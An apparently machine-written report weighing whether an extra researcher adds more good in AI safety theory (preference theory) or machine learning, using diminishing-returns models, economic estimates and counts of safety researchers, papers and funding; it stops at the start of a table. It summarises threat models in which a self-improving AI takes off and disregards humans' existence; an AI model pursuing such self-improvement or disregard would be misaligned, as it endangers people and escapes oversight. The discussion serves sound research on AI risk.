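# Whether an extra researcher adds more in AI safety theory or in machine learning

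## The 2010 argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by finding patterns in data, and it includes much of the work that makes AI more capable. The question of where one more researcher would do more good matters to people with the training for either field and to anyone who funds them.

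One answer appeared in autumn 2010 on LessWrong, a site about human reasoning whose readers also often discussed advanced AI. A commenter suggested that a capable person would help the world more by formally studying what people want, which supposedly nobody was doing, than by joining the many people already working on AI. The suggestion was four sentences long and came during an argument over whether anyone should be building advanced AI at all.

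### Goertzel's essay

The 2010 argument was about Ben Goertzel's essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). Goertzel was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad competence of a human mind. He argued against a belief he had often encountered around the Singularity Institute for AI, a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The belief was that anyone who moves toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause the involuntary end of the human race.

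In 2008 the Institute helped to fund OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project. For a time he held the title of the Institute's Director of Research, though he directed only OpenCog, and he was still an adviser when he wrote the essay. He was responding to readers sympathetic to the Institute, who had commented on a blog post about his AI work that building AGI without a proof of safety amounted to killing everyone.

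He had never found the argument for this belief set out in one place, so he assembled it himself from four claims:

1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may soon drift into something with little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: the system improves its own design over and over, becomes vastly more intelligent, and leaves humans little hope of stopping it.
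4. A hard takeoff that starts from a system without a proof of friendliness will probably end in a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the claims. He found the claim about random minds plausible but was much less persuaded by the rest. Human value has changed many times, and it seemed fairly robust to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but he expected a gradual path to it and saw no way to estimate its odds with confidence. He accepted that AGI could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but he objected that people had shown the disaster to be possible and then talked as if they had shown it to be likely.

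He also doubted that anyone could deliver the proof. A proof holds only under its assumptions, and a proof about a working AI system needs assumptions about the machine that runs it, and therefore about physics. Physicists sometimes revise their theories, and a revision could make the proof irrelevant.

Suppose someone proved that systems of a certain design always achieve a goal G. Those systems would be safe only if G captured what people mean by "safety" or "friendliness", and nobody knows how to turn those everyday notions into a precise G. Goertzel thought that people grasp their own values largely through practice and empathy, and that a machine would best pick them up by dealing with people. He called one proposal for supplying G, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, incredibly infeasible. In that proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute suggested that a machine work out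 what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.

His remaining doubt was about computing power. Even with physics and G settled, he did not believe anyone could prove in advance that a system would stay close to its starting goal, unless the system needed far too much computing power to be practical. He had sketched such a design, called GOLEM, and judged it too wasteful to build. He suspected that any system that reaches high intelligence on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He based this on neuroscience and his own design work but did not derive it, so it is weaker than the point about G.

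Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) had a similar disagreement about how to reason about the world in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, took probability theory as the standard for good reasoning. Goertzel answered that the theorems supporting it assume too much. One of them requires that different routes to the same conclusion always yield the same estimate, which only a mind with unlimited computing power could guarantee. Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can still approximate an ideal, and that science succeeds because it does so better than faith or tradition. The same dispute applies to any formal theory of what people want, since the theory would describe a more consistent reasoner than the people it is about.

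### The exchange on LessWrong

LessWrong readers discussed the essay within days, in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel* (2010). Some shared his doubts about proof but rejected his conclusion. One pointed out that even if nobody can know that any course of action is good, that does not make it good to pursue one anyway. Another thought a complete proof infeasible, partly because the proof would be as likely to contain bugs as the program. But this reader saw a continuous spectrum from building an AI and hoping for the best to waiting for a formal proof, and wanted researchers to push toward the proof end. If this reader is right, theoretical work could be worth doing even if no one ever completes a proof.

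The remark about preference theory came out of a side discussion about spending. A reader had brought up Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist who studied extreme disasters. Weitzman argued that when people are unsure of the probabilities themselves, the expected cost of a catastrophe may not be finite, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails. The reader agreed with Jim Manzi, a critic of Weitzman, that uncertainty alone cannot justify spending, because otherwise one would have to spend all one's money on the most obscure danger imaginable.

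A reply turned the discussion to the marginal effect of effort, meaning how much danger the next unit of effort removes. Effort that goes to one existential risk (a risk of human extinction or something comparable) is not available for another, so this is the useful way to compare work on climate policy, asteroid defence and arms control.

The reader who had raised Weitzman thought that AI was a very hard problem and that even a computer that can do what a mouse can do was probably a long way off. The reader considered work toward it harmless and interesting, and saw no reason yet to shut down anybody's research.

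A second commenter answered, "Consider marginal utility." This commenter said that many people work on AI, machine learning and computational psychology, while nobody works on preference theory, the formal understanding of our goals under reflection. The commenter then asked whether the world would be better off with a qualified person working in those fields or on preference theory.

The first commenter said this might be true but called it "a separate point". The commenter tentatively thought it was a good idea to prepare preference theory so that it would be ready when AI caught up, but thought campaigning against AI research would be less useful and less likely to work. Someone else then suggested letting limited AI systems solve the problem, and the discussion turned to that idea.

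The two commenters were partly arguing about different things. The second had proposed only a choice of career, not a campaign, and the first nearly agreed with that choice.

### The terms

Economists use "marginal utility" for the benefit a person gets from one more unit of a good. In the LessWrong comment, the unit is a researcher and the benefit goes to the world, so this report uses *marginal value* to mean the good that one more unit of effort does, given what people are already doing. It can differ sharply from the value of a whole field. A hospital may owe most of its successes to its forty surgeons, but if it has no anaesthetist, it probably needs one more than it needs another surgeon. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) made a similar distinction in June of that year, when it described the risks and upsides of AI as enormous but judged that the Singularity Institute was not a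 strong opportunity for a donor.

*Capabilities research* lets AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply. *Safety research* is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes *AI alignment*, which concerns the goals that systems pursue. A single project can be both capabilities and safety research, because the first is defined by its effect and the second by its purpose.

*Preference theory* is the formal study of what people want, including their *preferences under reflection*, which are what they would want after learning more, thinking longer and resolving conflicts among their present wants. For example, a woman's present preference is to own a dog. She learns that the breed she likes needs two hours of exercise a day, thinks through a winter of early mornings, and notices that she also wants to spend three months of every year abroad. She decides that she would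 rather walk a neighbour's dog at weekends than own one, and this is her preference under reflection.

A formal theory has to make each step of that story precise, including which facts she should learn and in what order. If she had first looked after a friend's dog for a month, she might have given up the travelling. The theory must then either specify which of the two outcomes counts or imply that she has no single reflective preference. For an AI system meant to act on her behalf, the answer would be part of the goal G that Goertzel thought nobody could write down.

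The claim that nobody worked on preference theory was wrong if taken literally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, devised formal tools for representing the strength of preferences as numbers. Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963 produced what the encyclopedia describes as the first complete systems of preference logic, which uses logic to study the structure of preferences.

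Most of this work takes a person's preferences as given and studies their structure. Reflection comes in when those preferences have gaps. For example, someone who knows that she likes option A best may never have ranked B, C, D and E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes some gaps of this sort as resolvable in exactly one way, and gives lack of knowledge or reflection as their most natural cause. But for the woman with the dog, reflection overturned a preference she already held, which is harder to formalise.

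Scholars of preference also saw gaps in the subject. LSE's *Daniel Hausman*, the notice for a December 2010 talk by the philosopher, describes preferences as the central notion of mainstream economics but notes that economists say little about what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* likewise notes that no unified treatment serves all the disciplines that use the concept. The commenter's claim is fair if limited to formal accounts of reflective preferences that an AI system could use, which almost nobody was working on.

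### The premises

With the unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. The good that a researcher does by entering a field depends on what that person adds to the work already under way there.
2. Many people work on AI and machine learning, and almost nobody works on preference theory.
3. Other things being equal, one more researcher adds more to a field with few people than to a field with many.
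4. Preference theory matters enough, and a capable person can make enough headway in it, for the advantage of its small size to count.
5. The person choosing has the ability and the interest to work in either field.

Therefore that person will do more good in preference theory than in machine learning.

The commenter stated the head-count and the condition about ability, and appealed to marginal utility, which supplies the first premise. The commenter left the other two premises unstated, and most of the difficulty lies in them. The idea that an added researcher counts for more in a small field is a case of diminishing returns, which has exceptions and can take several mathematical forms.

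The premise covers both importance and headway, but a problem can be important even if researchers can't make headway on it. One participant in the *Ben Goertzel* thread argued that even a roughly human set of values is hard to build into a machine, and that most AGI programmers underestimate the difficulty. If so, a good theory of preferences would be very valuable, but that doesn't show that researchers could make headway on one. A field may be empty because nobody has thought of entering it, or because able people have looked and found no way to make progress, and a head-count alone doesn't show which.

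Yudkowsky took the emptiness as a reason to act. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a meeting with the Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He said there that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was to do it. Goertzel considered the philosophical questions ill-defined and probably unsolvable, so he would have taken the same emptiness as a warning.

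### Two claims that people run together

One claim in this debate is that an added researcher contributes more in a small field than in a crowded one. A separate claim is that faster progress in AI may itself be harmful, because powerful systems could arrive before anyone knows what goals to give them. The second commenter made only the first of these claims, although the comment was a response to a remark about shutting research down.

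Either claim can be true without the other. Goertzel believed that advanced AI would cure diseases and that people would die because of delay. Someone who agreed with him could still advise a young mathematician to work on preference theory because machine learning already had plenty of people. Someone who thought that preference theory was hopeless and that AI was moving too fast would advise the mathematician to stay out of machine learning and do almost anything else.

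The claim that machine learning is crowded somewhat weakens the claim that an extra researcher does harm by speeding it up. If one more researcher barely changes the pace of the field, that researcher will usually do little harm this way. A tiny change of pace could still matter if the stakes are high enough, but then so could a tiny advance in theory.

The case for campaigning to slow AI down needs even more assumptions, since it requires both the claim about speed and some chance that the campaign will work. A much later essay, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, parodies how people worried about extinction treated that option. In the parody, they spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good super-AI and give up. They then dismiss the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would mean coordinating many people. The essay presents this as an error. The parody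 is one insider's impression, but the first commenter in 2010 was just as doubtful that a campaign could succeed.

How much of the 2010 argument still holds depends on three questions. How steeply do returns to effort fall as a field grows, if at all? Can preference theory progress enough for a capable person who enters it to have results after ten years? And can researchers keep safety work separate from capabilities work? If a better account of what people want also makes AI systems more useful, and so speeds up their development, someone who leaves machine learning for preference theory may still be advancing AI.

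## When one more researcher adds more in a small field

A researcher who joins a field adds to its output, and that output does some good in the world. Let Y(n) be the output of a field with n researchers, and let v be the good that one unit of output does, which stands for the field's importance. One more researcher then has a marginal value of

v × (Y(n + 1) − Y(n)),

which is close to v times the slope of the curve Y at n. If the slope falls as n grows, the field has diminishing returns. The 2010 comment relied on this fall but gave no idea of how steep it is, and the size of a small field's advantage depends almost entirely on that.

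With constant returns, Y(n) = kn, where k measures how productive the field is. Every researcher adds k, whether they are the first or the ten-thousandth.

With logarithmic returns, Y(n) = k ln n. Y rises by the same amount each time n doubles, so going from 10 researchers to 20 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The slope is k/n, so an extra researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field.

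Power-law returns, Y(n) = kn^λ, cover the intermediate cases. An extra researcher adds about kλn^(λ−1). If λ is 1, returns are constant. If λ is 1/2, output grows with the square root of n, so a field needs four times as many people to produce twice as much.

Suppose preference theory has 10 researchers and machine learning has 10,000 (round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple), and v and k are the same in both fields.

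| Returns | Output | Added by one more researcher | In a field of 10 | In a field of 10,000 | Advantage of the small field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | k ln n | k/n | 0.1k | 0.0001k | 1,000 times |
| Square-root | k√n | k/(2√n) | 0.158k | 0.005k | about 32 times |
| Constant | kn | k | k | k | none |

For any power law, the advantage is 1,000^(1−λ), which is below 6 when λ is 0.75. So knowing that machine learning has a thousand times as many people isn't enough to determine whether an extra theorist adds a thousand times as much as an extra machine learning researcher or only the same amount.

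The last column also shows how much more important or productive machine learning would have to be than preference theory for an extra researcher to do equal good in either field. If returns are logarithmic, it would have to be 1,000 times as important or productive. If they follow a square root, 32 times would be enough.

### When nobody works on a problem

The LessWrong commenter said that nobody worked on preference theory, not that ten people did, and the logarithmic formula fails at zero. When n = 0, the slope k/n is infinite, and so is the gain from adding the first researcher. Taken literally, the formula would favor any problem with no researchers over every problem that already has some.

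The square-root curve is also infinitely steep at zero, but the first researcher adds a finite amount, k√1 − k√0 = k. A logarithmic curve also gives a finite answer if we write output as k ln(1 + n/m), where m is a positive number. The slope is then k/(n + m), so the first researcher adds roughly k/m.

The number m could stand for useful work that people have already done in neighbouring fields. Ramsey, von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, did a good deal of work that preference theory can use. But nobody knows how to measure m, and when n is zero the slope depends entirely on it, so an m of 1 gives a slope ten times as steep as an m of 10. An empty field is a reason to expect a large advantage, but we can't calculate how large without knowing m.

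### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

People who compare causes often split marginal value into three factors. GiveWell and the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours both used an informal version. *Scale* is the good that solving the problem would do, *neglectedness* is how little effort it receives, and *tractability* is how much progress a given increase in effort would bring. The factors multiply:

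(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra researcher).

The middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra researcher. The third factor depends on field size, since one more person is a 10% increase for a field of 10 and a 0.01% increase for a field of 10,000. Anyone who uses the framework and treats tractability as a fixed property of the problem has therefore assumed logarithmic returns, often without noticing.

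Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) arrived at nearly the same three factors from a formal model in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He considered problems so unfamiliar that nobody can guess their difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten, such as economical fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, and writing down a concrete description of our values. The last of these is close to the aim of preference theory.

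In his model a problem stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold, and then it falls all at once. Nobody knows the threshold. Someone who is unsure even of its order of magnitude can spread their belief evenly across orders of magnitude, from x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, up to y, the most. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

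Suppose that a theory of preferences under reflection could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and that each of the four factors of ten in that range has a 25% chance of containing the amount of work needed. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success and takes 90 researcher-years of work, while adding the same amount by going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 90,000.

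The slope of this formula is 1/(z ln(y/x)), so the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem is proportional to 1/z. Cotton-Barratt got a similar result, α/z, from a Pareto distribution, a power law with a long tail, where α depends on how thick the tail is. Neither result holds everywhere. Below x the even spread gives no chance of success, so the first people to work on an untouched problem may be unable to solve it themselves. Their work still helps, because later researchers start from where they stopped.

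Cotton-Barratt found that an extra unit of effort is worth kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier and z is all the effort that has ever gone into the problem. B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Because z includes past effort, a field of ten people with decades of work behind it is less neglected than its current head-count suggests.

For rough estimates where other people also fund the work, he used pB/(R ln(y/z)), where B is the annual benefit of success, R is current annual spending, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For fusion, he guessed $5 billion a year in spending, $1,000 billion a year in benefits, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times the amount so far, which gave about $22 of benefit for each extra dollar.

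Most fields contain many problems rather than one. Cotton-Barratt argued that returns are still roughly logarithmic if the problems range widely in difficulty and the harder ones don't tend to be more valuable. For example, a field might have ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, all equally useful. If researchers start with the easiest, they solve the first ten in 10 researcher-years, the next ten in another 100 and the last ten in another 1,000.

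He also modelled researchers who know nothing about difficulty and work on every problem in parallel. After 1,000 units of effort, the rate of return was about a quarter of the rate after 200. The logarithmic rule predicts a fifth, so it slightly underestimated the return once the field was crowded.

This argument depends mostly on problems varying widely in difficulty. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, argues that the familiar story about picking the low-hanging fruit first largely assumes its conclusion. Returns might not fall in this way in a field where each result opens up questions that nobody could have attempted before.

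Logarithmic returns have some historical support. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Counting notable people is a loose way to measure progress, as Cotton-Barratt admits. Still, if preference theory is young and machine learning is mature, no single row of the table fits both fields.

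### What economists have measured

Economists have mostly studied how research productivity changes over time. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It found that research effort was rising substantially and productivity was falling sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. The chip industry, for example, needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density at the pace of Moore's law.

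"Harder" depends on what one counts. *Should-Read*, Equitable Growth's note on the paper, questions why the paper's scale should be the benchmark. On that scale, going from a thousand transistors on a chip to two thousand counts for as much as going from a billion to two billion. Measured by transistors added, chip researchers have become far more productive.

There is a second difficulty for anyone choosing between fields. Productivity can fall over time because researchers have used up the easy ideas, or because so many people work at once that they duplicate each other. A growth model due to the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, separates the two:

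rate of progress = L^λ × A^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and A is the stock of knowledge. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers at a given moment less than doubles the speed of progress. If β is above 0, the growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates unless more researchers arrive.

The effect of crowding at a given moment depends on λ, and at least one estimate of λ exists for software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a value of about 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for human labour on Stockfish, a chess program. If both fields behaved like Stockfish, an extra researcher would add about 63 times as much to the small one (1,000^0.6). GATE relies on Stockfish because it had by far the best data, but a single chess program is weak evidence about machine learning and even weaker evidence about a branch of philosophy.

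The most recent estimate for AI research is of the ratio λ/β, the long-run return to research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) took A to be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a system needs half as much computing power to reach the same level of ability. When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assumed that both triple every year, which gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1. On this estimate, 10% more research effort goes with about 10% more efficiency in the long run.

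That looks like constant returns, which would weaken the claim that crowding makes machine learning a poor choice. But Cunningham and colleagues also report that AI capabilities, as measured by an index from the research group Epoch AI, rise roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. If better algorithms work like extra computing power, as they assume, tripling research effort adds about seven points to the index whether the field starts out small or large. The same research then has constant returns in efficiency and logarithmic returns in capability. Which row of the table applies depends on whether the good or harm comes from efficiency or from capability.

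The figure of 1 is rough, and the paper presents it that way. The paper has no data on how AI companies divide their research budgets between staff and computing, and the estimates of efficiency growth it lists range from 1.5 to 10 times a year. Using those extremes in the same calculation gives returns of about 0.4 and 2.1.

Computing power also grew very fast in the years the data cover. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that such estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from hardware, or that only hardware made possible. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings only small gains unless developers have a lot of computing power, when the gains are large.

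Earlier estimates are no more certain. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Erdil and colleagues got median values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of problem-solving software, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. None of these studies covers preference theory or anything much like it, so they can inform only the machine learning side of the comparison.

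### The value of finding something sooner

If one mathematician doesn't prove a theorem, another often will later. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that a discovery is worth only the benefit of having it sooner. He repeated a colleague's joke that winning the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that a person was capable of important work but didn't do it.

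In *Superintelligence odds and ends V*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) expected the joke to anger his colleagues but thought the underlying view wise and balanced. Bostrom had added in a footnote that he did not want everyone to abandon pure mathematics. He suggested that some of the best minds, at the margin, might move to theoretical problems where it matters whether the answer comes a little sooner.

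How much sooner the solution arrives depends on how many other people are working on the problem. In Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is the number of researchers working on the problem in the year it is solved. That is a tenth of a year, or about 36 days, with 10 researchers, and 53 minutes with 10,000.

Researchers in a crowded field also risk doing what someone else is about to do. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research, advises researchers to work out which innovations will appear anyway, because everyone's work adds less when several groups discover the same thing independently.

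Häggström noticed an odd consequence of Bostrom's view. Two of Häggström's friends announced a proof of a well-known problem, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day that another group announced a different proof. Suppose that a proof would have taken ten more years if neither group had worked on it, and that a second proof adds nothing to the first. On Bostrom's view, each group's work was then worthless because the other group's proof would have arrived at the same time, even though together the two groups brought the result forward by a decade.

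The puzzle is serious for anyone who awards prizes, but it matters less to someone choosing a career, who only needs to know what would change if they entered the field. That reasoning becomes a problem if many people follow it at once. If both groups had left for less crowded fields, nobody would have proved the conjecture that day.

Unlike most pure mathematics, preference theory may have a deadline. Finishing the theory ten years before any AI system could use it does no more good than finishing it the day before, but finishing it the day after may be too late. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next thirty years, and researchers would otherwise finish the theory within that period. Finishing it 36 days sooner then has about a 1 in 300 chance of meeting a deadline that would otherwise be missed. How much that chance matters depends on how bad it would be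 to miss the deadline.

### Objections

A field may be empty because it is hopeless, as Goertzel suspected of this one. The usual reply is that solvable problems differ less in tractability than people suppose. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling the effort would be expected to solve, and takes 10% as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same progress. The essay argues that most problems that can be solved at all are at least that tractable. With a thousandfold advantage from neglect, the small field would still be ahead by a factor of ten after a hundredfold penalty for difficulty.

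This reply works only for people who already accept logarithmic returns, since the essay derives its range from them. With square-root returns the advantage is 32, and a hundredfold penalty would more than cancel it. The range also excludes problems that have no solution. Cotton-Barratt agrees that tractability collapses if a problem is probably impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, or certain to stay out of reach for a long time, like sending people to other stars.

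Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, put AI safety in that second class. In an interview quoted in *Superintelligence 29*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he compared it to working on overpopulation on Mars. One reader answered that Mars would show clear signs of filling up, but that the point at which safety research becomes feasible might not be obvious and might come too late.

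Until people thought of giving goals to a powerful machine, few needed a theory of preferences precise enough to program. That lack of demand would explain why so few researchers have worked on one just as well as the problem's difficulty does.

Researchers in small fields also lack colleagues. A newcomer to machine learning finds supervisors, standard problems and reviewers who can quickly spot mistakes. In a field of three people, a newcomer may spend years on an approach that another colleague would have rejected at once. Up to some size, each new member may add more than the last, because each makes the others more productive. If λ were 1.5 at every size, the larger field would have the 32-fold advantage.

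Machine learning is very unlikely to still have increasing returns at 10,000 people, so λ can't be the same at every size. The small field is on the rising part of its curve and machine learning is on a flatter part, and an extra researcher can still add more in the small field. But joining the small field is a bigger gamble than the table implies. If a field needs 20 people before it produces anything useful, the eleventh accomplishes nothing unless at least nine more follow. Someone who brings others in could add far more than their own papers do, while someone who arrives alone and leaves after five years could add nothing.

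Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern suggests that diminishing returns set in early, even in young fields. But his data probably include little from fields that died out because they had too few researchers.

Personal fit can also outweigh the ratio, and the formulas ignore it because they treat researchers as identical. With logarithmic returns, a person would have to be 1,000 times as productive in machine learning to do equal good there, which is implausible for anyone who can do both jobs. With square-root returns the figure is 32, and with λ at 0.75 it is under 6. It is easy to imagine someone being six times as productive in work that suits them as in work that doesn't. A gifted engineer with no feel for formal philosophy may never contribute anything to preference theory, however large the ratio.

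The LessWrong commenter avoided this by asking only about a qualified person. That restriction is fair, but it is still hard to tell who is qualified, because people discover what they are good at through teachers and quick feedback, which small fields lack.

The advantage may also be temporary. Cotton-Barratt's formula uses the amount of effort going into the field when the solution arrives, and a field that is tiny today may be crowded by then. If preference theory grows to 1,000 people before it succeeds, an extra researcher-year today brings success forward by about nine hours instead of 36 days.

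Cotton-Barratt assumed for simplicity that other people's spending doesn't respond to one's own, but noted that this could be wrong in either direction. Early work may show others that a field is worthwhile, in which case the pioneer gets some credit for the work they do there. Or others may see that someone has taken the best opportunities and go elsewhere, where whatever they achieve offsets part of the loss to the field. In both cases, how much the first researcher adds depends on what later researchers decide, which nobody can infer from the field's present size.

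### If capabilities research does harm

So far we have assumed that v is positive in both fields, so progress in machine learning is good and one more person just adds less of it. If progress in capabilities is instead harmful on balance, then v is negative for capabilities research, and so is v times any upward slope.

The conclusion no longer depends on diminishing returns. Suppose returns are constant, so that an extra researcher adds k units of output in either field, and a unit is worth +1 in preference theory and −0.1 in machine learning. The researcher then does k of good in preference theory or 0.1k of harm in machine learning, however many people each field has. Increasing returns in machine learning would only increase the harm.

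An extra researcher does less harm in a crowded field, though. If returns are logarithmic and 10,000 people already work in machine learning, the same researcher does only 0.00001k of harm there. Nearly all of the difference between the two careers then comes from whatever good the theory does.

Not everyone agrees that the sign is negative. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He finds that if only the interests of people who already exist count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, and moving quickly is best under many settings of his models. Someone who gives heavy weight to future generations could easily reach the opposite answer, since those generations would lose everything in a catastrophe and very little from a delay.

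## How many people and how much money each field has

The LessWrong commenter said that many people worked on AI and nobody worked on preference theory, but gave no numbers. Researchers have since counted the people, papers and money in AI safety, and the field is now far from empty. Preference theory is only a small part of that field and needs a separate count.

### Around 2010

The Singularity Institute took in $914,898 in 2010 and spent $644,669, according to its tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. About a sixth of the income came from its programmes. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's study of the Institute's accounts up to 2009, attributes all programme income to an annual conference, the Singularity Summit.

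Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011. His notes (Karnofsky 2011) list four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 to $80,000, and a few research fellows who received room and board and, in some cases, $1,500 a month.

Very little of this effort went into preferences. Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Michael Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of confusing subjects such as nutrition, and Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the Institute's ideas into academic journals. The fellows were working on models of friendliness, but also on decision theory and on what the apparent absence of aliens implies for humanity's future. One of the Institute's main theoretical questions was how a system could repeatedly rewrite its own code without changing its goal. In that question the goal is already given, whereas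 preference theory is about what the goal should be. So the commenter's "nobody" was close to the truth, even at the Institute, where such work was most likely to be found.

Machine learning already had its own journals and annual conferences by then. Its researchers must have outnumbered the Institute's by at least hundreds to one, but the Institute had only about ten, so a more exact ratio would mean little.

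### People working on AI safety

In 2022, the usual estimate was that about 300 people worked on AI safety. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) noticed that an introduction to effective altruism and 80,000 Hours both gave this figure. The introduction cited a few sources, including AI Watch, and as far as the commenter could tell, 80,000 Hours relied on AI Watch alone. The two estimates therefore shared a source, so their agreement added little evidence.

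*Safety Research & Resources* reports a 2025 count of about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one) in technical safety research, at 68 organisations, and another 500 in governance and policy. The count covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses, for example, a professor in an ordinary computer science department who works full-time on safety. The same page cites a looser estimate from 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including academics and staff at the large AI companies.

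The technical group was growing by about 21% a year. If that continued for ten years, 600 people would become about 4,000.

Company staff are the hardest to classify. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) catalogues research agendas and estimates how many people work on each. It puts safety teams at under 5% of all staff, including those who do no research, at one large AI company and under 1% at another, with three more in between. At Meta, according to the review, safety is "integrated into" capabilities research, so the number of safety researchers there depends on how one defines safety research.

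Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by correcting its outputs. Most of them belong to the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product. The same person may train a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow instructions better. Counting these teams along with the 600 could nearly double the number of technical safety researchers.

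### Papers

Paper counts cover universities better than head-counts do, but they depend even more on definitions. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up 2% of AI research, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. *How we define AI safety* explains that the Observatory had to write its own definition because the field has no widely accepted one.

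The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 11,829 English-language safety articles by American authors from 2019 to 2024. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The definition of safety is broad. The engineering company Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most articles, which suggests that the count includes a lot of work on topics other than the goals of advanced AI.

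*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a narrower definition and a smaller pool of papers. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, by title and abstract, and counted 2,328 as safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3% (nine papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, though the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. The count omits workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears, and the paper acknowledges that the boundary with neighbouring topics such as truthfulness is fuzzy.

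Most of the growth came from outside specialist safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that could be checked had one. Many researchers are evidently entering the field without encouragement from the people who built it, which lowers the value of persuading one more to enter.

These paper counts also measure effort. A hundredfold rise in papers doesn't mean a hundredfold rise in safety, because a field can produce many papers on questions that don't matter much.

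### Money

Totals for safety funding are much less reliable. A machine-written summary in the Longterm Wiki gives $110–130 million a year for technical safety research. That estimate deserves little weight, although it works out to about $200,000 for each of the 600 researchers, which is plausible for salaries, computing and offices.

Philanthropic support comes mainly from Open Philanthropy, which authors thanked in 120 of the conference papers. They thanked the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. These counts don't measure how much money each funder gave.

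Arb Research puts Google DeepMind's 2024 spending at £1.3 billion (about $1.7 billion), which is around 14 times the wiki's total for technical safety. Arb notes that this figure leaves out most of the cost, such as the computing for DeepMind's Gemini models. Some of the money pays for safety research rather than capabilities, but the missing computing costs are probably far larger.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, spent $6.5 million in 2024, ten times as much as in 2010. The money came largely from savings. According to ProPublica, MIRI received $595,907 in contributions in 2024, less than the $756,002 it received in 2010, even before adjusting for inflation.

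| Measure | Date | Figure | Main omission | Source |
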